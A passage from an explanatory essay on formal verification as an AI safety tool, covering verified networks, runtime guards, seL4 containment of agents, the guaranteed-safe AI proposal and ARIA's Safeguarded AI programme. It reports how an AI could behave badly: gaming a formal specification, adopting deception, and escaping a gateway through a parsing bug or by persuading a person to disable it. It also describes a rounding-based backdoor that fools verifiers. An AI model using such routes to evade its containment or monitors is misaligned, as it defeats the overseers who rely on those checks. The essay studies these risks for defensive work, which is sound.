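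Some of the properties tested are more ambitious. The collision-avoidance rules cover whole regions of flight situations. Another set of competition problems, on simple control tasks, requires a safety condition to hold in every state of the controlled system within stated limits. The designers of these problems included a model of the system's motion in the network. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and refuting it in six. But the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters, and the states had two to six dimensions.

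Verifying a small network that guards a large one may also be enough. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant for this. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the small network classifies. To create a property, the designers reworded a sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier checks whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

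The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and much of the box may correspond to no sentence at all. Even with these simplifications, 61% of the properties turned out to be false. A verified filter of this sort is better than an unverified one, but the proof applies only to boxes of numbers, and the evidence that a box captures a meaning still comes from samples.

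Proofs about a network are most useful when people can specify what they want in terms of its numerical inputs and outputs, as with a flight controller or a sensor. If a developer offers such a proof for a chatbot, people should ask which inputs it covers and what it rules out.

### Proofs about numbers the computer doesn't use

Most verifiers prove facts about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while real computers round. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. A computer that works in this format calculates

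16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0,

because the 1 disappears in rounding. In the 64-bit format the answer is 1. It is also 1 in the 32-bit format if the computer does the subtraction first. Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the result can depend on the machine, the software, and even how many inputs the machine handles at once.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker can exploit such differences when the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, extended the attack to differences in the order of operations. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added units that perform sums like the one above, so that the network works normally when the sum comes out one way and gives wrong answers when it comes out the other. One version read 98.11% of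 pictures correctly when a graphics processor handled them ten at a time, and 0.11% when it handled them one at a time.

They then tested eight well-known verification methods, including earlier relatives of α,β-CROWN, on five such networks. All eight methods caught the easiest attack on the order of operations. All eight missed the attack based on precision and the hardest order-of-operations attack, though none of the eight computing environments tested triggered the latter. The methods may have reached correct conclusions about the exact network, but the machine was running a different one.

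These faults are less of a concern when the network's builder is trustworthy and the proof leaves a comfortable margin, because somebody planted them deliberately and rounding changes the output of an ordinary network only slightly. That reassurance is weaker for networks from untrusted suppliers and for borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues had to write rules for borderline cases in 2026. They checked every counterexample on one fixed version of the software and put those that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate class. They admit that no such rule gives a verdict independent of the machine.

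The gap looks possible to close, at a cost. Szász and colleagues note that if the order of operations is fixed and known, a verifier that follows the same order and rounding gives valid bounds. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. If the order is unknown, they suspect that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard. But a verifier needs only a safe limit, and numerical analysts have one that holds for any order: roughly, the number of additions, times the relative error of one rounding, times the sum of the sizes of all the terms. For the calculation above, that is

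2 × (1 ÷ 16,777,216) × 33,554,433 ≈ 4.

A verifier that allowed for an error of 4 would not certify a network whose behaviour depends on whether this sum is 0 or 1. Allowing for rounding everywhere would loosen all the bounds, especially for large models, which often run at lower precision than 32 bits.

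## Proving properties of the software around the network

A network acts on the world through ordinary programs that deliver its text, run its code or pass its commands to machines. A developer can prove properties of these programs instead of the network. Such a proof doesn't depend on what the network outputs, so it holds even if the network is faulty or has bad aims.

### Checking every output

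Many answers are much easier to check than to find. An unproved network can therefore propose answers while a small verified program decides which ones to release:

1. A person writes a specification that every acceptable answer has to meet.
2. The network produces an answer and a proof that the answer meets the specification.
3. The checker goes through the proof. If every step is valid, it releases the answer. Otherwise it releases nothing.

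Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a checker of this kind inside CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. One step of the translation assigns a program's variables to the processor's few fast storage slots, and two variables that the program needs at the same time must not share a slot. Finding a good assignment is hard, and the usual method is difficult to prove correct. Leroy left that method unproved and wrote a simple verified checker that looks for clashes in its output. If the checker finds one, CompCert stops with an error.

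Every answer the system releases meets the specification, whatever the network does, but the design doesn't guarantee that the system will release any answers. Similarly, a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified under Leroy's definition, although it is useless.

A sound checker also withstands repeated attempts, because it never accepts an invalid proof, however many the network submits. If the checker were instead a language model that approved one bad answer in a thousand at random, a network that submitted 5,000 bad answers would get at least one through 99.3% of the time. However, even with a sound checker, repeated attempts can find any gap in the specification. If the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

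Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, list plans, schedules, software and physical designs as outputs that conventional tools can often check. They warn that a tool may be unable to check an original design, as when an aerodynamic simulator can't handle a lopsided aeroplane. Conversation is even harder to check because nobody can write a precise specification of harmless advice.

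### Taking over in time

When a network controls a machine, a simple controller can serve as a backup. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI if the aircraft strays.

If crossing the limit even once would be a disaster, the controller has to take over beforehand. Suppose a network drives an unmanned truck towards the edge of a quarry at 10 metres per second. The truck can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5, and a monitor checks its position ten times a second.

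1. The worst the network can do before the next check is accelerate fully. The truck would then cover 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres per second.
2. Stopping from that speed takes 10.2² ÷ (2 × 5), or about 10.4 metres.
3. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control only if the edge is at least 11.42 metres away. Otherwise the reserve controller brakes.

A monitor that braked only once the truck was within its current stopping distance of the edge, 10 metres, could let it go 1.4 metres over. Repeating the calculation at every check, with the truck's current speed, ensures that the truck always has enough room to brake. It then never goes over the edge, whatever the network does, provided that it starts with room to stop, its sensors measure the distance correctly and its brakes work.

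A reinforcement-learning system also needs this protection during training, because it learns by trying actions. A *shield* is a program that blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. To build one, engineers list the system's possible states and every possible result of each action, then work backwards from the accident. Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered squares, with a staircase at square 0. Square 1 is so slippery that a robot there may slide down the stairs whatever it does. The floor is dry from square 2 onwards.

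1. Mark square 0 as unsafe.
2. Mark every square on which no action is certain to avoid the unsafe squares. This adds square 1.
3. Repeat until there are no more squares to add. On square 2 the robot can stay where it is, so square 2 is safe.
4. On each safe square, block every action that might lead to an unsafe one. On square 2, this blocks a step towards the stairs.

If the robot starts on a safe square and the engineers' list is complete, the robot never falls, even while its actions are still random. If the slippery patch extends to square 2 and nobody recorded it, the shield will let the robot stand there. The robot may also never learn to avoid the stairs by itself, so removing the shield after training would be dangerous.

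### Restricting what the network can reach

An AI agent that runs commands on computers needs a different sort of barrier. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what memory, devices and communication channels each program can use. Engineers could use it to confine an agent:

1. They put the agent, the company's passwords and the internet connection in separate compartments.
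2. They give the agent's compartment a single channel, which leads to a small gateway program.
3. The kernel blocks every other route.
4. The gateway compares each request with fixed rules, such as a list of permitted addresses, and forwards only requests that comply.

According to the seL4 project, proofs for some configurations show that a program cannot change data without permission, interfere with other programs' access to resources or learn their information without permission. These guarantees hold whatever the agent does. They don't cover the gateway's rules, so engineers have to verify the gateway separately.

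Large models run on many processors at once, but the seL4 project lists its multicore version as unverified. It may therefore be more practical to run the gateway on a separate, simpler machine that all the agent's traffic must pass through.

### The case for minimal trust

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialise in the safety of critical computer systems, make a general argument for designs like these. Testing alone can't show very high reliability, so engineers also need to understand in detail how a critical component works, and nobody understands a trained network that well. A safety claim should therefore assume as little as possible about the network and rest on components that engineers do understand, which Bloomfield and Rushby call guards.

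They also quantify the value of this understanding. If engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that a guard contains no faults, *n* hours of testing without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. The test alone would give only even odds of another *n*. The evidence can build up in stages. A product that needs to run safely for a billion hours over its lifetime may need only 100,000 in its first year, when few copies are in use. Showing that takes 10,000 hours of testing, and each year's experience then supports the next. This reasoning doesn't work for the network itself, because nobody can justify 95% confidence that it has no faults. Like any inference from tests, it also assumes that the software and its environment stay the same.

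The main obstacle is perception. A guard can check the position of an aircraft with conventional instruments, but recognising a pedestrian takes machine learning. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But as Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car's software kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never determined her path. A verified guard that relied on the same software would have checked the car's actions against incorrect information about the road.

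A guard that uses only simple sensors avoids this dependence, but its interventions are crude. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main AI system correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. They suggest adding a second AI system between the two, which might change lanes before the guard has to act. Because the guard still provides the safety guarantee, the second system only has to be good enough to make emergency stops rare. Nuclear plants similarly use a limiting system to reduce how often the fully trusted shutdown system has to act. Another option is to change the task, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

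For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend external guards over safeguards trained into the model, because trained safeguards depend on the same model of the world as the outputs they are supposed to control. They consider it infeasible to guard artificial general intelligence, because nobody can list its hazards in advance and its model of the world may not correspond to ours. Minimal trust therefore suits systems with a known job and measurable limits, but most fears of catastrophe concern systems that lack both.

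### How well verified software has held up

seL4 and CompCert are the best-known pieces of verified software. The figures in this table describe early versions and come from Leroy and from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code | about 5,900 lines, plus an unproved parser, assembler and linker |
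| Proved part | 7,500 lines of C | the 5,900 lines |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | about 32,000 lines |
| Work | about 25 person-years, including design and coding | about 3 person-years |
| Main theorem | The code does exactly what its specification says | The translated program behaves as the original does |

The seL4 team produced fewer than two lines of working code per person per day, with 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C. Some of that time went into new research and tools, so a second, similar project should take less effort. The seL4 and CompCert proofs have both since grown. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended the seL4 proof to access control and to the binary instructions that the processor runs. The CompCert compiler now handles almost all of C on four processor families.

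The seL4 project reports that nobody has found verified code departing from its specification since the team completed the main proof in 2009. The verified code is now about 10,000 lines long. Over the same period, engineers found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including its start-up code and its assumptions about hardware. Both findings are the project's own, but the contrast is informative because the same team wrote both kinds of code.

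Outsiders tested CompCert by building Csmith, which generates random C programs, and comparing the results from different compilers. They found bugs in every compiler they tried, 325 in all. In CompCert, six bugs in the unproved part that reads the source code silently produced wrong instructions. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number, though another tool caught the invalid instructions. The developers responded by extending the proof to more of the compiler. The seL4 project reports that testing the 2011 development version for about six years of processor time then found no wrong instructions.

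Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three research prototypes that coordinate data across several servers. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols, and found none. In the rest of the software they found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk. One server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces. Another bug let a user hide a second command inside an ordinary request.
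- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could cause incorrect programs to pass as verified.
- Two were in specifications. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could violate what users expected.

The code and specifications containing these bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, which makes them practical to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. But an AI agent trying to escape would need only one such bug, and the hidden-command bug is the kind it could use against a gateway. The errors in the tools also make it unclear how far to trust a proof at all.

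### Programs that AI writes and proves

At two lines a day, few companies would verify much software, but AI may make verification far cheaper. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Max Tegmark, gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that the programs meet the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proving to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires a more explicit proof. The three sets of problems also differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

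On a narrower task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. All these results date from September 2025, and current models probably do better.

A success rate of 27% is less alarming for safety than it sounds, because the checker rejects any program whose proof fails, and the developer loses only some computing time. An AI programmer that fails 73% of the time could be valuable if it never gets a wrong program past the checker, although a chatbot with that error rate would be useless. However, the checker must reject proofs that assume a step instead of proving it, which these languages allow.

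Success on the benchmark's thousands of separate, short problems doesn't establish that a model could maintain a proof as large as seL4's, which was too large for any one person to keep in mind. People also still have to decide what a program should do. If a model writes both the specification and the code, it can make the same mistake in both, and the checker will still accept the proof. In Bursuc and colleagues' tests, adding a description in ordinary language made little difference to success rates, which is unsurprising because the checker compares the program only with the formal specification.

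### What a proved barrier lets through

The kernel enforces whatever permissions people give it. If an engineer mistakenly lets the agent's compartment write to the gateway's memory, seL4 will allow it without violating any theorem about the kernel. Several test incidents involving AI agents in 2026 arose from misconfigured environments. For some configurations, seL4 comes with a verified program that sets up permissions exactly as a written description states. This prevents errors in the setup, but the description itself can still be wrong.

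The theorems also depend on the hardware working correctly, and attackers can sometimes make it malfunction. An agent confined to one channel has fewer opportunities to try such attacks, but it may still have some because it runs on that hardware.

People are a harder problem, because the network is useful only if the barrier lets some of its output reach them. A gateway can confirm that a message is short, contains no computer code and goes to the right person, but not that it won't persuade that person to switch the gateway off. If the network may only answer yes or no, a reviewer can think through the consequences of both answers. But a message of 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms, too many for a reviewer to consider. The same problem arises with a long series of short answers, since a thousand yes-or-no answers can form about 10³⁰¹ different sequences.

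Narrower outputs are safer but less useful. For example, a checker could announce only that a theorem is true and withhold the proof. Nobody could be manipulated by the text of the proof, but mathematicians would lose the explanation, which is often the part they most want. An agent limited to twenty approved websites is easier to contain than one with access to the whole internet, but worse at research. A company whose competitors accept fewer restrictions will be tempted to add exceptions, each of which gives the agent another way to escape.

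### Verified tools and capable agents

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, wants formal verification to be among the safety methods in use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he also welcomes using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on making AI itself safe. He argues that hand-written or generated code will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using networks for those. He adds that someone can easily turn a safe tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot.

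Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to extract algorithms from networks and turn them into proved code partly answers the first point. If it works, fewer tasks will need a network at run time. But it requires a specification for each task, and nobody has one for giving good advice or choosing a promising research project, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection holds for those tasks.

The designs in this section answer the second point better because they don't depend on the network remaining a tool. A shield that blocks a robot's unsafe movements works the same way whether a person requests each movement or a program requests them in a loop. But it protects people only from robots that have one, and when anyone can download a model's weights, the person who writes the loop can leave out the shield.

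## Proving that an AI system's actions are safe in the world

A verified gateway can control where a message goes, but not what the reader does with it, so a proof about harm needs a description of the world outside the computer. The shield for the robot near the stairs used a very small description, a list of squares and possible slips. Dalrymple and colleagues want to write such descriptions for roads, laboratories and power grids, and eventually to apply the method to AI systems more intelligent than people.

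### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification defines which results are acceptable. The verifier works out whether the system meets the specification in the modelled world, and produces evidence that other people can check.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross a path that people use. Its *policy* *π* is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it has observed so far. The world model *m* gives the possible results of each action. Here, the model includes a one-in-a-million chance that the brakes fail on each attempt. It also allows a person nearby to either step out or stay put, but assigns no probability to either. The specification *ψ* turns a policy and a model into a number between 0 and 1, here the probability of a collision. That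 probability is 0 if the person stays put and 10⁻⁶ if the person steps out and the robot brakes. The verifier therefore reports a range from 0 to 10⁻⁶, and the robot passes if that range lies within the permitted limits, such as below 10⁻⁵.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend leaving people's choices open in this way because a model that accurately predicted human behaviour would be a form of artificial general intelligence. The proof then holds for every human action the model allows. However, the robot has to be more cautious than it would be with a good forecast, and the proof doesn't cover a person throwing a box at it unless the model includes that possibility.

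The definition of a guaranteed safe system adds three conditions:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the modelled world.
3. The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it errs towards overestimating the danger.

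The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the network. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with chess, where the rules are much simpler than a policy that plays well. Modelling the world may likewise be easier than interpreting the network that acts in it. But chess is a favourable example, because people wrote its rules and know all of them.

The proposal also includes precautions in case the model is wrong. A monitor checks whether events stay within what the model allows, and hands control to a simpler trusted system if they don't. Operators can also approve the AI system for a short period, so that the proof has to cover only that period.

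### Which levels count as a guarantee

For each part, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building it by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The numbers in different columns are not comparable.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
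| 2 | Learned causal models, compared with ones scientists made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomly varied tests |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with learned parts for some human concepts | Automated search for failures |
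| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Written by AI in parts that people audit | The same, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | Also measures how much remains unchecked |
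| 9 | | | Proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. A system at level 0 for either the model or the specification can't satisfy the definition, which requires both, and they treat some of the levels in between as borderline. One system can also mix levels, for example if engineers model a sensor very rigorously but the people around it only roughly.

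The definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit. A developer who calls a system "guaranteed safe" may therefore have proved that harm is impossible, proved an upper bound on its probability, or made an estimate whose current error nobody knows.

A safety guarantee can also depend on statistics through its world model. Up to level 3, the model may come from machine learning, so its accuracy has to be estimated from samples. A level 9 proof about a level 2 model is therefore a valid deduction from an estimated premise. Developers will naturally advertise their highest level, so an assessor should ask for the level of all three parts.

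### One DNA order, from specification to certificate

Some companies make DNA to order, which helps medical research but could also help someone build a dangerous virus. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens sequences before anyone makes them and verifies that each one's risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. The specification rules out sequences that could help produce pathogens or poisons, and the world model relates molecular structures to disease. The example does not show a certificate.

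A certificate is easier to write for a narrower goal that the paper also mentions, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Here is how one might work, with invented numbers:

1. The specification says that no strand may contain 50 consecutive letters of any pathogen on an official list. The list has ten million such stretches.
2. The world model says that the machine makes the strand somebody ordered, except that it gets each letter wrong with a probability of at most one in 1,000, independently of the others.
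3. A customer orders a strand of 3,000 letters, which contains 2,951 stretches of 50. The verifier compares each with the whole list, about 30 billion comparisons, and finds at least ten differences every time.
4. The machine could therefore produce a listed stretch only by making ten particular mistakes. For each comparison, the probability is at most 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰.
5. Adding up all the comparisons gives at most 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per strand. If the machine makes a trillion copies, the probability that any of them contains a listed stretch is at most 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 7.5 nines for the order.

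The certificate consists of the comparisons and this calculation. A regulator can repeat both on a computer to test the claim, without anyone having to make a trillion strands.

The certificate still depends on its assumptions. Somebody had to measure the error rate of one in 1,000, and a faulty valve could cause many errors at once. Real machines also sometimes skip letters, which this model doesn't include.

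The specification leaves larger gaps. A customer could order a pathogen in short pieces from several companies and join them, or order a variant different enough to pass the comparison. A new pathogen won't be on the list. The proof also covers only what one machine makes. Proving the paper's broader example, which concerns what people could do with the product, would require far more knowledge of biology.

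### Proofs down to the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that start from physics. In their plan, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would first build simple components, such as sensors, memory and processors, and prove that each one meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems and prove that those are safe too. A chip built this way could refuse to run outside a given area, stop working after a set date, or erase its secret keys when someone opens it.

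These goals are attractive because people can specify them exactly, and each would be useful even if the rest of the plan failed. They would also address attacks on computer memory, which can defeat a program even when its code has been proved correct. But a chip that works exactly as its owner intends doesn't help if the owner runs a dangerous system on it.

### Bounds from many theories

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another of the paper's co-authors, proposes a system that accounts for uncertainty about which world model is right. It would keep many theories of the world, updating each one's weight according to how well it predicts new data. Before allowing an action, the system would consider how likely harm is under the most worrying theory that is still plausible.

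Probability theory gives an exact meaning to "still plausible". Suppose that one of the theories is true and started with weight *w*. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, its weight will never fall below

*δ* × *w*,

however much data arrives. The system can therefore consult every theory with at least this weight, and block an action if any of them puts the probability of harm above a chosen limit. Unless the improbable has happened, the true theory is among those consulted, so every action allowed really does stay within the limit.

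Say the true theory started with a weight of 1%. For three nines of confidence (*δ* = 0.001), the system has to consider every theory with a weight of at least one in 100,000. For nine nines, it has to consider every theory down to one in 100 billion. At that point, some eccentric theory will probably predict harm from almost any action, including doing nothing. More data reduces the weight of wrong theories, but only if their predictions about that data differ from the true theory's.

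The bound also assumes that the true theory was among the candidates from the start. Calculating the theories' exact weights takes too much computation, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that neural networks could approximate them, with errors that shrink as the networks get larger and train for longer. The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit of network size and training time, unless somebody can bound the remaining error. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for other systems.

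### A £59 million programme changes course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ends in 2027. David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, was the programme's first director. ARIA (2025) described the aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would use world models and proofs to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped that working examples would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

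Mathematicians were to design the languages for models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would train AI systems to use them, and other teams would try the results in industry. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of these languages. Nine teams received money to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

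ARIA had offered a single £18 million grant for the training work, the middle part of the plan, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. It then cancelled the competition and redirected the money to the mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that, given recent progress in AI, he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

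ARIA later cancelled the second round of industrial applications too. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat interface. The demonstration made most sense if companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this assumption wrong. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the paper, took over as director.

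In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, Ammann judged a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By December 2026, ARIA was backing eight projects, with £22 million in funding, that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include the containment of AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a further £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each successful team, with an October deadline.

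Results in the original fields are still preliminary. ARIA highlights a team working on medicine supply chains that interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled its processes mathematically and identified promising uses. The team is now building and testing tools with industrial partners. This is sensible groundwork, but it is still far from an AI system that runs a supply chain with a proved limit on harm.

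ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics, not because a proof failed, so the change doesn't show that the original plan was impossible. But the programme now concentrates on software, where formal verification already worked and the world model may need to describe little more than what an attacker can do. Success there would be only limited evidence that the approach can work for roads, laboratories or people.

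### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Engineers who use formal verification often object that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, where harm happens. Software checks for the rover that landed on Mars in 2021 covered bugs in the program but not the parachute, the weather or the ground. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

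Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, which was close to the limit of what computers could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. A simulation also requires data on the initial state of the system, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 million gigabytes. On this view, nobody will soon prove that a new virus is harmless, let alone that a chatbot's answer won't be used as propaganda.

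Useful proofs often need much less, which partly answers the objection. The DNA certificate didn't require simulating a patient, and the warehouse robot's model didn't have to predict what anyone would do. A model can be crude as long as its errors overstate the danger. This is a good defence of the narrow claims, and some critics of the proposal have attacked a far more ambitious task than the one its supporters had in mind. However, the objection still holds for two other AI systems in the paper, one that would stabilise the climate and one that would judge whether any DNA sequence could cause harm.

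Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can carry out complicated plans, such as a takeover, with high reliability. They argue that such a system must be able to predict the results of its actions, so a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a verifier needs more from a model than a planner does. An AI system planning a catastrophe could succeed with a model that covers only the routes it intends to use, and correct its course as it goes, while a verifier has to check every route. The system's model might also exist only as billions of weights that nobody can audit. The argument shows that some good predictive model can exist, which isn't enough for a verifier. It also doesn't cover catastrophes that nobody plans, such as two automated systems reacting to each other in an unexpected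 way.

A proof can mislead if it relies on a wrong model of the world. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that a policy may pass the verifier under the agent's own world model and still be catastrophic in reality. For example, an agent that underestimates the risk of detection may conclude that deception is its best policy. The proposal partly answers this objection, because the verifier can use a separate world model that people can audit, but an error in that model would cause the same problem. *Epistemic Traps* also points out that the proof covers a fixed policy, while an agent that keeps learning may adopt a policy nobody verified. Time-limited approval helps, provided the agent's policy stays fixed between approvals or the verifier checks every output.

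AI may also help build the models. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that explores an unfamiliar puzzle, works out its rules and writes them in the proof language Lean. It can then prove that some goals are unreachable, even by sequences of actions it never tried. If a prediction fails, the explicit rules make it possible to trace the faulty assumption. So far, the system has only handled small puzzles in which each action has an immediate, visible result. It also has to make a mistake before it can correct it, so this method is poorly suited to catastrophes.

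Even with an accurate model, people need to know that the proof describes the machine they are using or inspecting. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell which network is answering. A regulator who inspects a DNA machine would have to confirm that its circuits match the design. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-proof components would help, but people would still have to trust the factory that makes them. Ammann lists this as an open problem, along with how a company could let outsiders check a proof without revealing its secrets.

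### Whether a guaranteed system could compete

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The framework largely avoids this problem, since it keeps the network and checks its outputs. Competing is still difficult, because checks cause delays and a cautious verifier rejects some good actions. A guaranteed trading system that is never wrong will still lose money if it waits a minute for a proof while its rivals act at once.

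Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost to fall over time. A company that relies on thorough tests has to repeat them for each new AI system, while a good specification and world model can serve many systems. They also argue that certificates would help rivals and governments trust one another, as inspections do in nuclear treaties. Both arguments are plausible for a stable field such as railway signalling, but where the world keeps changing, people will have to keep revising the model.

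Another objection was that AI would become good enough to help with the proofs only when it was already dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training an AI system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it could write proofs while knowing little about the outside world. The objection has instead been answered by general-purpose AI models, which acquired much of this skill sooner than Dalrymple expected. This makes proofs easier to produce, but models of the world and specifications have become the bottleneck. The people who write proofs also increasingly use the kind of AI they are trying to make safe. A sound proof checker will reject false proofs, but it won't catch a subtly wrong model of the world that the AI suggested. Ammann's plan therefore leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

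ARIA's experience supports the worry about competition. A gatekeeper reduces the danger from powerful AI only if people use it, and they have little reason to use it when unguarded systems are freely available. A law could change that by requiring a certificate for certain uses. Without such a law, the approach will spread mainly where customers already pay for proof of safety, as airlines do.

### Saying what must not happen

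Byrnes argued that nobody can specify in advance what an inventive agent should do, and that a clever system would find loopholes in any list of what it must not do. A verifier guarantees that the agent obeys the list exactly as written, but a capable agent will still search for the best plan the list allows, which may exploit a loophole.

Suppose a hospital tells a robot to keep a patient's heart monitor within a safe range. The robot could satisfy the rule by attaching the monitor to somebody else, even though a normal reading is a good sign in ordinary care that the patient is well. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may therefore have to be very accurate, especially for a system that plans well.

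They consider learning the specification from human behaviour, but warn that even infinite data may not determine what people want. Someone who always takes the stairs might enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts. Years of observation may fit both explanations equally well, but the two explanations lead to different advice if she breaks her leg.

A cautious specification closes more loopholes by forbidding a wider range of effects. For example, it could require the agent to have no incentive to influence anything outside its task. The most likely result is that the agent does nothing, because almost every useful action has side effects. Doing nothing may also break a rule against letting people come to harm.

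The best way out of this dilemma is to list what the agent *may* do. A robot that installs solar panels could have permission to move within the site, fix panels to marked positions and speak a few dozen set phrases. It can't exploit a loophole involving the neighbours' electricity supply if none of its permitted actions affects that supply. Byrnes could fairly reply that this robot isn't the inventive agent he had in mind, since the method works by giving up inventiveness.

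Engineers can sometimes specify how a whole system should behave even when they can't specify its parts. For a self-driving car, they can define a collision with a pedestrian in terms of positions, even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels. A safety proof then has to show that the car avoids collisions despite the errors its cameras might make, which requires some limit on those errors.

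Effects on people's minds are much harder to specify. A good teacher and a good propagandist both change what people believe, and no formal definition reliably separates them. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of an agent's actions at the point where they leave the system. It deliberately excludes truthfulness and manipulation because they depend on the output's meaning, but a chatbot does nearly all of its good and harm through that meaning.

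Another risk is that a language model asked to write the specification will change its meaning. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on translating 303 reasoning problems into formal logic. Sometimes a model changed a premise or substituted a different concept, and another language model acting as judge could miss the change. A similar error in a safety specification could lead to a valid proof that the system obeys a rule nobody intended, because the logic checker examines only the translation.

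### Tasks that suit the proposal

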